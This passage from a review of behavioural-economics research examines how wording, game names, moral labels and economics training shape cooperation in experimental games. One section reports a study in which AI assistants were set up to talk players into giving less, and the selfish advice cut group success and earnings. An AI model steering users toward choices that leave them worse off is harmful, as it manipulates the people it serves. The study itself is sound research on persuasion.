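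"Steal" also implies that the money already belongs to the other person. Even wording that isn't loaded can affect whose money people think it is. In *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, Bergh and Wichardt (2018) compared three standard sets of instructions for a dictator game in a classroom. Seemingly small differences between them gave students different ideas of who was entitled to the money. Dictators allocated an average of 52 per cent to the recipient when the instructions made the task look like dividing a sum, compared with 35 per cent when they made it look like being generous with one's own money. A change in wording may therefore lead people to share more by changing whose money they think it is, without changing their values.

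Other experiments support the idea that words can change how people judge an act. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can reject the proposal at a cost to both. Capraro and Vanzo describe a study by Eriksson and colleagues in which responders rejected offers less often when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction" than when they called it "costly punishment". A responder has already seen the offer, so he has nothing to predict, like the second player in the experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues. That experiment changed the name of the game, which made no difference to the second player, whereas Eriksson and colleagues changed the name of the act.

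Laura Mieth, Axel Buchner and Raoul Bell found something similar in 2021, using a prisoner's dilemma in which players could pay to punish their partners after each round. Some players chose between "A" and "B", and others between "I cooperate" and "I cheat". The moral labels made players more willing to punish a partner who had defected, even when they had defected themselves. The labels raised cooperation only when the partners also punished defectors. Some of those players may have cooperated because they expected punishment, in which case the labels worked partly through players' expectations.

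### Preferences that depend on the description

Most theories of social preferences cannot account for an effect like that of "steal". In these theories, a person can care about other people's money as well as his own, but his utility depends only on who gets what. A dictator who "steals" 50 cents ends up with the same amount as one who declines to "boost" a stranger, so the theories predict the same choice under either wording.

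Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue that utility should depend on the language of the description too. A simple function of this kind is

*U*(*a*, *d*) = *x*(*a*) + *w* × *M*(*a*, *d*)

where *a* is the act, *d* is its description, and *x*(*a*) is the money the player gets. *M*(*a*, *d*) is how right the act looks under that description, from −1 to 1, and *w* is the amount of money he would give up for one more unit of rightness. In the extreme dictator game he chooses the generous option if *w* times the moral gap is at least 50 cents. Suppose that *w* is 40 cents. Under a mild verb with a gap of 1.0, generosity is worth 40 cents to him and he keeps the money. Under a harsher verb with a gap of 1.3, it is worth 52 cents and he gives the money up. His *w* is the same throughout, so in one sense he has the same values and applies them to an act that looks different.

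Without some limit on *M*, the function could fit any result, because a researcher could always say afterwards that whichever word increased generosity had made the act look worse. Ratings from other people, like those that Capraro and Vanzo collected, limit *M*, so researchers can predict which of two new verbs will produce more generosity before anyone plays.

The LENS model, set out in *Human behaviour through a LENS*, describes how the wording of a problem might affect people's choices. The letters stand for linguistic content, emotions, norms and strategy. In the model, wording triggers emotions and suggests norms, which together shape the choice. The word "steal" might make a dictator feel ashamed in advance, and it also brings to mind a rule against stealing. Emotions and norms can conflict, as when a player is angry at a partner who has defected but knows that the instructions present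 retaliation as wrong. The model does not specify which will prevail.

The experiment with six verbs does not test this account in detail, since nobody measured the dictators' emotions. Capraro and Vanzo say that their results do not show how words change moral judgements. LENS also separates expectations from preferences differently than the opening example does. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense includes beliefs about what others do and expect, so wording that suggests a norm may change both *p* and *g*.

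### Whether the results fit together

One possible explanation for the experiments' differing results is that the name of a situation changes what people expect others to do, while a moral verb changes how they judge an act. Names would then affect choices in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, and a word like "steal" would affect choices in both. This fits the main findings of Ellingsen and colleagues, Goerg and colleagues, and Capraro and Vanzo.

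It also helps explain why take versions usually reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and in public goods games but, when they affect dictators, often make them more generous. In Keser and Späth's (2021) *Charitable Giving*, people donated significantly more when the money was described as belonging to a charity rather than to them. If taking looks worse than not giving, a dictator has a stronger reason to hold back. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has the same reason, but he also expects his partner to take. Suppose that the take version raises his guilt from 2 to 2.2 and lowers his estimate of cooperation from 0.55 to 0.40. The estimate he needs in order to cooperate falls from 0.50 to 0.45, but his actual estimate is now below that, so he defects.

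However, the evidence from dictator games is too mixed to rely on heavily. *Charitable Giving* lists two earlier studies in which a taking frame raised donations to charity and one in which it did not. With students as recipients, four studies found no effect and others found larger transfers. Capraro and Vanzo suggest that a taking frame affects judgement in some cases, citing Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, who found that ratings of what was socially appropriate predicted how much dictators gave. But Goerg and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon Gächter, Leonie Gerhards and Daniele Nosenzo in which framing changed people's views of fair sharing but not their generosity.

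Several findings also don't fit the proposed distinction between names and verbs. Bergh and Wichardt compared classroom instructions that contained no moral verbs, yet the wording changed how much dictators gave. Students apparently inferred from it who owned the money, which is neither a prediction about another player nor a judgement of an act. Columbus and colleagues found that a name affected behaviour through perceived conflict, and that neither beliefs nor preferences explained its effect. In the Bonn experiment, people with the same expectations contributed different amounts under different wording. In the earlier experiments, relabelling the dictators' action made no difference, so it may take a word as strong as "steal" to change how people see an act.

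The name of a game probably affects cooperation mainly by changing what players expect of each other, because the effect has tended to disappear when players don't have to guess what others will do. The evidence that moral words change preferences is narrower, and depends heavily on one verb in a game played for 50 cents. It also assumes that "steal" did not also change what dictators thought the recipient expected. An experimenter could check this by truthfully telling every dictator what the recipient expected to receive, and then varying the verb. If "steal" still made dictators more generous, guilt about disappointing the recipient could not fully explain the effect.

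## Economics students and changing national vocabularies

In the experiments so far, players read some wording and made their choices within the hour. Economics students meet individualist terms in lectures, textbooks and exams for years, so studying them may show the effects of long exposure. The 77 economists in Buchter and colleagues' first experiment defected more than other players did. This may be because selfish people choose economics, which researchers call selection. It may also be because economics makes its students more selfish, as the theory of self-fulfilling economics predicts, which researchers call training or indoctrination.

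Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, list three ways economics training might make students more selfish. Students repeatedly meet a model of a person who cares only about himself, and may come to see him as normal. They may also use the model as an excuse for selfish choices they already wanted to make. Or they may reduce cognitive dissonance by adjusting their values to fit what they practise in class.

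### How economics students play

The best-known early comparison is a public goods experiment that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published in 1981. First-year graduate students in economics contributed an average of 20 per cent of their money, while all other players contributed 49 per cent. Frank, Gilovich and Regan point out in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) that the other players were high-school students and undergraduates, so the groups differed in more than their subject. The economics students were also probably mostly men, while half the others were women.

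Frank and colleagues consider the difference in sex the more serious problem, because men in their experiment were 24 percentage points more likely than women to defect. If the same difference applied to contributions, an all-male group would contribute about 12 points less than a mixed one, which would explain less than half of the 29-point gap. But a later team failed to replicate the result.

Frank and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with students at Cornell University, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars. Students met in groups of three, talked for a while, and then each chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Some groups could promise to cooperate, although nobody could enforce a promise or find out who had broken one. The table shows how often students defected:

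| | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All 534 choices | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Groups that could make promises | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Groups that could not | 71.8% | 47.3% |

Frank and colleagues estimated the gap between economics majors and other students at 17 points, with a margin of error of about 15, after allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the experiment. The gap nearly disappeared when students could make promises, so the economics majors were not simply indifferent to other people. Many of the players came from courses that taught the prisoner's dilemma, and some may have treated the game as an exercise whose answer they already knew.

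Economists differed less from others outside the laboratory. Frank and colleagues surveyed 576 American professors and found that 9.3 per cent of economists gave nothing to charity, compared with between 1.1 and 4.2 per cent in other groups of disciplines. But only 75 economists replied, so that is seven people. The economists gave 91 per cent of what one would expect from their incomes, and reported volunteering slightly more than average.

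Most later experiments also found that economics students were more selfish. Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2023), in *University students, economics education, and self-interest*, reviewed 29 studies and reached the same conclusion. However, individual results were mixed, and "economics students" often included students of business, accounting or marketing.

The way a question is presented can matter as much as the subject a person studies. In 2006, Ariel Rubinstein asked students how many workers a profitable firm should dismiss to raise its profits. Economics students chose the most profitable option more often than others did. *Side Effects May Include Selfishness?* (Dzionek-Kozłowska, Malaczewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that this difference largely disappeared, in Rubinstein's study and two follow-ups, when the question gave profits as a formula instead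 of a table. With the formula, students of every subject tended to maximise profit. Economics students may therefore differ from others partly because they more readily see a decision about people as a calculation.

### Separating selection from training

If economics trains students to be selfish, the gap between them and other students should widen as they progress. Frank and colleagues found such a pattern in the groups that could not make promises:

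| Defection rate | Economics majors | Other students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second year | 73.7% | 53.7% | 20.0 points |
| Third and fourth year | 70.0% | 40.2% | 29.8 points |

Two thirds of the gap between older economics majors and other older students already existed among the younger ones. The gap widened by ten points because other students became more cooperative while economics majors changed little. If training explains this widening, it may have prevented a change that university or growing up normally brings about.

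But these are different students at different stages, so the pattern could also arise if the more cooperative economics majors switched to other subjects. Frank and colleagues therefore gave the same students a questionnaire in September and again in December. It asked, for example, how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100, and how likely a stranger would be to return theirs. More answers shifted towards dishonesty in a microeconomics course whose teacher specialised in game theory than in one whose teacher studied development in China. Answers shifted least towards dishonesty in an astronomy course.

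This became the most famous evidence for a training effect, but it is weak. Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues object that the paper gives no sample sizes or significance tests for the survey, and does not report how many students moved towards honesty. In 1996, Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen repeated the survey with larger groups and found no significant differences. They also left envelopes containing money in classrooms. According to Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, people were more likely to post the envelopes left in economics classes than those left in other classes.

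Frey and Meier (2005), in *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, had far better data on real decisions. Each time students renewed their registration, the University of Zurich asked them by letter whether they wanted to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier obtained 96,783 of these decisions, made by 28,586 students over five semesters. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for other students.

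The new students had to decide whether to give before their first lecture, and those in economics and business already gave less. At Zurich, students spend about two years on a common course before choosing between economics and business. During that course, those who later chose business gave 61 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who later chose economics. Frey and Meier conclude that the lower generosity was almost entirely due to the kind of people who choose business.

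Frey and Meier's data also show how easily a researcher could mistake selection for training. Business students in the later stage of their degree were over 7 points less likely to give than one would expect from students in the earlier stage. But when they compared each student only with himself or herself at other times, Frey and Meier found no significant drop; the students who reached the later stage were a different mix of people.

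One of their estimates suggests the opposite, though they do not discuss it. When the same students are compared over time, those in other subjects became more likely to give after their first semester, while economics and business students did not. The difference is statistically significant and resembles the pattern that Frank and colleagues found. But it is one estimate among several, and an earlier paper, Frey and Meier (2003), reports that willingness to give fell more among medical and veterinary students over their studies than among economics students.

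### One lesson, assigned at random

Researchers can't randomly assign students to an economics degree, but Ifcher and Zarghamee randomly assigned a short lesson. In 2016, 276 students at Santa Clara University in California played four games, read a lesson on a screen, and played the games again. They didn't learn the results of any game until the end.

One lesson said how people should play. It assumed that "all individuals are self-interested" and maximise their payments, and it recommended working out the best reply to every choice the "opponent" could make. This is close to the individualist text that Buchter and colleagues used. A second lesson reported how people actually play, for example that proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 45 per cent on average. The control lesson explained only how economists describe games. The table compares the first lesson with the control:

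| | Self-interest lesson, before and after | Control lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of $20 | $8.76, $4.70 | $8.37, $7.76 |
| Gift in the dictator game, out of $20 | $4.89, $3.10 | $5.07, $4.72 |
| Contribution to the public good, out of $20 | $6.99, $5.99 | $6.83, $6.45 |
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 59%, 82% | 63%, 74% |

The self-interest lesson reduced offers and gifts significantly more than the control lesson did. Its effect fell just short of significance in the prisoner's dilemma (p = .055) and was not significant in the public goods game.

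The dictator game result is the most informative. The lesson included worked examples of the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma but not the dictator game, so students could not just copy an answer. The names of games have generally failed to affect dictators' choices, so a lesson seems able to influence dictators in a way that a name cannot. The lesson may make selfishness seem proper, or at least give students an excuse for it.

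Proposers who had read the lesson earned about the same on average as those who had read the control lesson. They kept more when responders accepted their offers, but more often ended with nothing. Responders accepted 82 per cent of proposers' offers before the lesson and about 66 per cent afterwards.

Students may have taken the lesson as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, since its title was "How to play games such as those you just played". The lesson on how people actually play had the same title and changed almost nothing, so the title alone cannot explain the effect. But that lesson described behaviour much like the students' own, so it gave them little reason to change. Ifcher and Zarghamee add that real economics students may also want to please their teachers, in which case this pressure is part of a course's effect.

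Teaching can also make students less selfish. *Can ethics instruction make economics students more pro-social?* (Konow, 2019) reports a classroom experiment in which students were more generous after lessons that stressed moral duty, although the lessons did not significantly affect cooperation.

### The same idea of fairness, but lower expectations

Economics students might behave selfishly because they care less about fairness, consider different things fair, or expect less fairness from others. Marwell and Ames could not tell which of these explanations applied. More than a third of their economists refused to say what a fair contribution was or gave answers too complicated to classify.

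Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, tested the three explanations with 165 undergraduates at a British university. One player, the proposer, had £12 and could offer any part of it to a receiver. A third player, the judge, had £7. He could accept the offer, or pay £2 to cancel it and divide the £12 himself. Every student played all three roles. They first said what they expected to be offered, then made an offer, then judged one, and finally said what would have been fair. The averages were:

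| | Economics (42 students) | Arts (60) | Sciences (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair offer | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| The offer they expected | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| The offer they made | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Cancelled offers they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

Economics students and everyone else considered almost the same offer fair. Economics students were also about as likely to mention fairness when explaining their own offers, though the study included too few of them to rule out a moderate difference. The groups differed most in their expectations. Gerlach estimates that economics students' lower expectations accounted for about 53 per cent of the gap in offers, close to the share that expectations could explain in Buchter and colleagues' second experiment.

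Arts students offered 54 pence more than they expected to receive and science students offered 81 pence more, while economics students offered what they expected to receive. So the arts and science students acted as if they were more generous than most people.

Gerlach interprets this to mean that economics students share the norm but follow it less because they doubt that others follow it. The judges' decisions fit this explanation less well. A judge can see the offer and doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do, yet economics students were far less willing to pay £2 to correct an offer they considered unfair. Gerlach argues that people who expect little compliance also feel less obliged to enforce a norm, but the economics students may just have cared more about the £2.

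That difference could also have lowered their offers. A proposer who would not pay to cancel an unfair offer may assume that judges won't either, and so see little risk in making one. Gerlach did not ask what students expected judges to do.

Frank and colleagues had already found signs that expectations are only part of the explanation. They asked students what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma if they knew that their partner would cooperate, so the students did not have to guess the partner's choice. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58 per cent said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of 41 students from other subjects. The choices were hypothetical and the groups were small.

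Gerlach's study cannot show where the low expectations came from, because he tested everyone only once. For *Economics students*, Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021) surveyed more than 500 students. First-year economics students already described themselves as more self-interested than other students did, and senior students also differed in this way. But only the senior economics students were more likely than others to think that people would refuse to work if unemployment benefits rose. The researchers conclude that selection explains students' preferences, while training explains their beliefs about others. The benefits question is a poor test of the claim about training, because economics courses teach directly about benefits and work. A student could learn this material without coming to expect unfairness from a stranger in a game.

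### Studies that follow students over time

To separate selection from training, researchers need to test the same students more than once and compare them with students of another subject, but few have done this. In her doctoral thesis, *Un estudio sobre el comportamiento auto-interesado en los estudiantes universitarios*, Miragaya Casillas (2022) counted 27 papers that tested both explanations. Twenty supported selection and 11 supported training, with some supporting both. But 31 of the 37 empirical papers in her review collected data only once. By her classification, five research teams had collected data over time, and three of them reported a training effect.

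Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues tested 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of a semester. The students, from four intermediate microeconomics courses and one nutrition course, played games for real money and guessed what others would do (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). The economics students began the semester slightly less generous, but both groups then changed by similar amounts. The researchers report that the economics courses, whatever their content, had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they expected others to be.

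This contradicts the idea that studying economics changes people's beliefs. However, students in an intermediate course have normally taken an introductory one. If that earlier course had already changed their beliefs, the change would look like selection in this study. A study of 207 students over one semester could also miss a small effect that builds up over a degree.

A longer and larger study did find a change. *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) followed more than 900 students in three successive intakes of a business and economics degree. The values these students reported became less prosocial than those of a comparable control group, and younger students changed most. The school had taught ethics and sustainability for years, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2022).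 Reported values were correlated with donations in a dictator game, but that doesn't show that the students' donations fell as their values changed.

Other recent results are divided:

- Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2025), in *Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?*, followed business and law students through a microeconomics course. They found differences mainly from selection and no evidence of training.
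- Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues asked 530 second-year students from seven programmes how likely they and others were to act honestly in six situations. Economics students, with 140 hours of economics behind them, did not expect more dishonesty than the rest. The study had no measurement from before the courses.
- Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, compared first-term and final-term students of business and social work in games about dividing money. They found signs of both selection and training, but from different students at each stage.

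On balance, the evidence favours selection over training. Economics and business students already differ from others when they arrive, and most studies of a single course find little further change. Training over a whole degree may still have an effect, and the best evidence for this comes from a business programme. Even if that effect were proven, we could not conclude that words caused it, because a degree also changes a student's friends, ambitions and career plans.

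Ifcher and Zarghamee's results are compatible with this. Their students read a few paragraphs about self-interest immediately before playing, whereas a student who took a course last year may not think of it during a game. Students who had already studied economics or game theory responded to the reading at least as strongly as the others, so their earlier courses had evidently not produced all the change that the reading could.

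### Individualist words in a nation's books

Some researchers have looked for a similar change in whole countries by counting words in Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned volumes. In *The Changing Psychology of Culture From 1800 Through 2000*, Patricia Greenfield (2013) found that words such as "choose" and "get" became more common in American books over two centuries, while "obliged" and "give" became rarer. British books showed the same pattern. She attributes the change to people moving from the countryside to cities, where they depend less on duties to those they know.

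In *Increases in Individualistic Words and Phrases in American Books, 1960–2008*, Jean Twenge, Keith Campbell and Brittany Gentile (2012) counted words such as "unique" and "self", and phrases such as "all about me". These became more common over this period, even after the researchers allowed for changes in communal words.

The counts are a rough guide to what people read or said, because a bestselling novel counts as much as one that hardly anyone read. Scientific writing also makes up a growing share of the collection, and biologists may use "individual" to mean a single animal. The words counted also differ from those used in the experiments. "Unique", for example, expresses a wish to be different, which need not mean pursuing one's own gain.

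If this change in language had made Americans less cooperative, we might expect players in more recent experiments to cooperate less. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, combined 511 American studies of prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, conducted between 1956 and 2017 with more than 63,000 participants. Cooperation rose slightly over that period.

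The correlation doesn't show that individualist words make people cooperate, or even that they do no harm, because any two quantities that rise steadily are strongly correlated. If one rises by 1 unit a year and the other by 0.1, the correlation is perfect, and fifty more years of the same trends would add no evidence that either affects the other.

A larger change in the other direction could also hide a harmful effect of individualist language on cooperation. If players had become richer and better educated by 2017, and this had raised cooperation by 8 points while individualist language lowered it by 3, cooperation would still have risen by 5. Yuan and colleagues found that cooperation rose along with city living, wealth, income inequality and the number of people living alone. Greenfield also links city living to individualist words, so the same social change may have increased both cooperation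 and the use of those words.

The experiments may also have changed in ways unrelated to national culture, such as how researchers recruited and paid players. Most players were students, who are not typical of the country.

The rise in cooperation makes it hard to defend the strong claim that individualist language has caused a collapse in cooperation between strangers. To detect a smaller effect, researchers would need places where the language changed at different times for reasons unrelated to cooperation. For instance, if some states made economics compulsory in schools years before others, researchers could check whether cooperation fell first in the states that adopted the requirement first.

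## How long the effect lasts

Ifcher and Zarghamee's students played minutes after reading about self-interest, and in many of the experiments on names each player chose only once. These results show that words can change behaviour, but not whether the change lasts, and it would matter much less if it disappeared within the hour.

An effect may persist while people keep playing the same game and seeing the same words, persist after the words are gone, or carry over to another game. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, the differences Buchter and colleagues found lasted ten rounds, but their players used the individualist or collectivist terms in every round.

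### How a difference can lock in or disappear

Suppose that 100 people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with changing partners. Twenty always cooperate, 20 never do, and 60 are conditional cooperators. In the first round, everyone expects 60 per cent cooperation if the game has one name and 40 per cent if it has another. In each later round, they expect the cooperation rate of the round before.

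If all 60 conditional cooperators cooperate only when they expect a cooperation rate of at least 50 per cent, they all do so under the friendlier name. With the 20 who always cooperate, the rate is 80 per cent, so everyone expects 80 per cent next time and the rate stays there. Under the other name, none of the 60 cooperate, and the rate stays at 20 per cent. A single 20-point difference in expectations thus creates a permanent 60-point difference in cooperation. Fifty per cent is a tipping point here, a value at which a small change moves a population from mostly one behaviour to mostly another.

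But people differ in how much cooperation they need to expect. If the thresholds of the 60 range evenly from 30 to 100 per cent, an expectation of 60 per cent is enough for only 26 of them, and cooperation in the first round is 46 per cent. That is less than everyone expected, so some of the 26 drop out in the next round, and so on:

| Cooperation rate | Same threshold, start at 60% | Same threshold, start at 40% | Different thresholds, start at 60% | Different thresholds, start at 40% |
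|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 20% | 46% | 29% |
| Round 2 | 80% | 20% | 34% | 20% |
| Round 3 | 80% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Round 4 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With these thresholds, any expectation above 20 per cent leads to disappointment, so the effect of the name is gone by round 4. Averaging cooperation over all ten rounds can conceal this, because the average is 24 per cent from the higher start and 21 per cent from the lower one, even though the last seven rounds are identical.

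Real players would adjust more slowly, because someone who meets one partner per round sees only a small sample of what others do. The example also leaves out any effect of the name on what people want. If a name made people with the same expectations of others more willing to cooperate, and they kept seeing it, the difference in cooperation could continue after their expectations became accurate.

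### Ten rounds under one name

Bernold and colleagues tested game names in both one-shot and repeated play. In their Zurich sessions, 188 people played a game titled "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or just "Game". The title headed every part of the instructions, and players had to enter it into the computer before they began.

Players first took a test of social value orientation. They then played the four-player public goods game, once without learning the result and then for ten rounds in groups that changed each time. After each of the ten rounds, they saw how their group had done. The table shows average contributions out of 20 points:

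| Name | Single game | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Community Game | 11.19 | 11.19 |
| Environment Game | 11.88 | 9.56 |
| Game | 10.48 | 8.33 |
| Wall Street Game | 11.48 | 7.44 |

In the single game, the names made no significant difference to what people contributed or expected of others. In the ten-round game, contributions were similar in the first round but then fell under "Wall Street" from 10.5 points to 4.6. The average over all ten rounds was significantly higher under "Community" than under either "Wall Street" or the neutral name.

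The game's name did not seem to affect contributions by creating more conditional cooperators (people who give more when others give more). When players were asked how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group, between 60 and 77 per cent were conditional cooperators, with no significant difference between names. "Wall Street" players offered somewhat more than "Community" players for the same contributions by others (p = .041), yet their actual contributions fell furthest.

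Most of the difference came from the 47 per cent of players whom the test classed as prosocial. Under "Community", their contributions fell from 76 per cent of their points in the first round to 67 per cent in the last. Under "Wall Street", they fell from 49 to 29 per cent. More individualistic players gave less and less whatever the game was called. Bernold and colleagues suggest that "Community" encouraged people who were already prosocial to act on it, even when others contributed little, rather than making anyone more prosocial.

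The figures for prosocial players fit this only partly. These players already gave 27 percentage points less under "Wall Street" in the first round, so most of the difference was there before they saw anyone else's contributions. They also started slightly below the 52.5 per cent average for all "Wall Street" players. That is odd, because they had just shown more concern than others for other people's money, and it may be due to chance.

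The sample is small, with only two sessions for each name. Players kept meeting people from their own session, so a few selfish players could lower contributions throughout it. Bernold and colleagues note that each session therefore counts as one independent observation. Even if the names had no effect, both "Community" sessions would have higher contributions than both "Wall Street" sessions one time in six. The reported p-value of .001 must come from a test that counts more than four observations, so it overstates the evidence.

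In Engel and Rand's one-shot games, competitive wording changed cooperation but team wording did not. In Zurich, "Community" raised contributions by 2.9 points over the neutral title, while "Wall Street" lowered them by only 0.9. Perhaps people start out assuming that they are meant to cooperate, so a friendly name helps only later, when cooperation would otherwise decline. An experiment with many more sessions could test this.

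### Wording whose effect shrinks with experience

Masiliūnas and Nax (2020) used more independent groups in *Framing and Repeated Competition*. They recruited 288 people, also in Zurich, for three two-player games. Each game lasted 20 rounds, with partners changing within groups of four, and each version of each game had 12 such groups.

In the "economic" version of two of the games, players decided how much to produce against a "competitor". In the economic version of the third, a contest, they bought "contest tokens" to win a larger share of a "prize". The abstract versions used only the terms "action" and "other participant". In every version, players chose a number from 0 to 1,000. The two players' combined earnings were highest if both chose 0. Selfish players would settle on 250, and players who wanted to earn more than their rival would settle on 500.

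The two production games differed in one important respect. In one, expecting a higher number from the rival makes it more profitable to choose a higher number yourself. Economists call this strategic complements. In the other, a game of strategic substitutes, it makes a lower number more profitable. If the economic wording only made rivals seem tougher, it should raise choices in the first game and lower them in the second. If it made people want to beat their rivals, it should raise choices in both. Masiliūnas and Nax estimated how much higher players chose with the economic wording:

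| | Round 1 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | +165 | +77 |
| Contest | +56 | +16 |
| Strategic substitutes | −5 | +31 |

The effect was significant at the start in the game of complements and in the contest, but never in the game of substitutes. It declined significantly only in the game of complements, where about half of it remained after 20 rounds. Masiliūnas and Nax conclude that the wording changed players' preferences a little but mainly changed their expectations, which they corrected as they saw what rivals chose.

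The payoffs suggest that expectations explain less of the effect than this. In the game of complements, a selfish player's best choice rises by only 25 when he expects his rival to choose 100 more. Expectations would have to differ by 660 between the two versions to produce a difference of 165 by themselves. If players had chosen the best reply to their rival's last move, the difference would have shrunk by three quarters every round instead of by half over the whole game. Players also tended to copy the last choice of whichever player had earned more, which may have kept aggressive play going after its original cause had weakened.

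In both Zurich experiments, a difference between the wordings lasted for 10 or 20 rounds, but it grew in the public goods game and shrank in the games of competition. The games themselves could explain this. In the games of competition, a selfish player who learns what rivals do has good reason to move towards 250 under either wording. In the public goods game, a conditional cooperator who sees others contribute has a reason to keep contributing, so groups that start with slightly different contributions can end up further apart.

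### Persuasion in every round

Unlike a game's name, which stays the same throughout, an adviser can produce new arguments each time. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave players AI assistants that tried to persuade them to contribute more or less. They recruited 1,283 people online to play in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player had 10 tokens and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80 per cent chance that a fictional flood would wipe out everyone's remaining tokens for that round.

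Players with an assistant entered a pledge, chatted with the assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made their final choice. Some assistants adapted their arguments to the player's social value orientation. Other players read a fixed message in favour of contributing, and a control group just made a choice.

| | Rounds in which the group reached the target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
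|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants raised contributions in the first round, but their effect faded even though the conversations continued. The selfish assistants had a larger effect, which remained significant throughout the game. Players did not profit from the selfish advice. Those with a personalised selfish assistant earned 19 cents less than the control group because their groups often missed the target.

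This study tested repeated persuasion rather than a label, so it cannot show how long a word would affect people who read it once. Møller and colleagues also report that the selfish assistants suggested larger changes, typically giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested giving one token more.

The cooperative assistants also had less room to increase giving, because the control group already gave 6.3 tokens on average and any tokens beyond a group's target are wasted. A player whose group had just succeeded therefore had a good reason to ignore advice to give more. The effect of selfish advice may have lasted longer because the results seemed to support the advice. When a group failed, its members learned that the others had given too little, which would make a conditional cooperator less willing to give in the next round.

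### When the message appears only once

In each of these experiments, players saw the wording or heard the arguments at every stage. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, showed players one of five messages only once, between rounds 10 and 11 of a 20-round game. The players were 320 students at Berkeley, in pairs that changed every round. In each round, a player could put up to 10 points into a joint account and got back 0.7 points for each one.

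| Message | Average contribution in round 10 | In round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| It is moral to treat others as you would like them to treat you | 1.11 | 4.38 |
| It is moral to maximise everyone's total payoff | 2.47 | 4.97 |
| A suggestion to contribute, with no moral reason | 1.77 | 3.70 |
| Blank | 1.64 | 2.18 |

Players who saw either of the two moral messages or the plain suggestion were told that following it meant contributing all 10 points. Contributions rose a little even after the blank message, probably because the pause felt like a fresh start. The moral messages raised contributions significantly more than the blank message did, but by the last rounds the groups that had seen a moral message no longer contributed significantly more than the other groups.

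The fifth message, the closest to individualist terminology, told students that game theory assumes rational, selfish people who maximise their own payoffs. It had no significant effect over the remaining ten rounds compared with the blank message. But contributions were already so low by round 10 that the message could not have reduced them much. It might have made more difference if students had read it before the first round.

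The effect of the moral message lasted longer in a second experiment, with 136 students, in which players could punish their partner by giving up a quarter of a point to deduct a whole point. The golden rule message, about treating others well, raised contributions by 3.11 points in round 11. In round 20, contributions were still 1.93 points higher than in round 10, whereas after a blank message they had fallen by 0.26 points. As in the first experiment, contributions had been falling before the message, so the threat of punishment alone had not stopped the decline.

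Dal Bó and Dal Bó suggest that punishment gives people another way to respond to a selfish partner. Without it, an annoyed player can only contribute less, which hurts his next partner instead of the selfish one. Punishment could also lower the thresholds in the example above, because a player who expects to lose points for being selfish has a reason to contribute even when he expects little from others. Labels may also depend on punishment. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), the labels "I cooperate" and "I cheat" raised cooperation only when partners punished defectors.

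The message also had more effect when players knew that others had read it. In a third experiment, Dal Bó and Dal Bó told students that there was at most a 50% chance that any other member of their group had seen their message, and the golden rule then had a weaker effect. A game's name printed at the top of everyone's instructions therefore has an advantage over a message that each person reads alone.

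*Weak moral motivation leads to the decline of voluntary contributions* (2009) offers another explanation of why moral appeals wear off. In its model, people judge the right contribution partly by a fixed ideal and partly by what they see others give. A player who sees others give little comes to think that less is required of him. He still cares about doing the right thing, and a reminder of the ideal can raise his contributions again for a while.

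### From one game to the next

Some effects carry over to a later choice made without any message. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2017) asked some dictators, before they divided 20 cents, what they personally thought was the morally right thing to do. All the dictators then divided another 40 cents without the question. Those who had answered it earlier gave away 25.5 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for the others.

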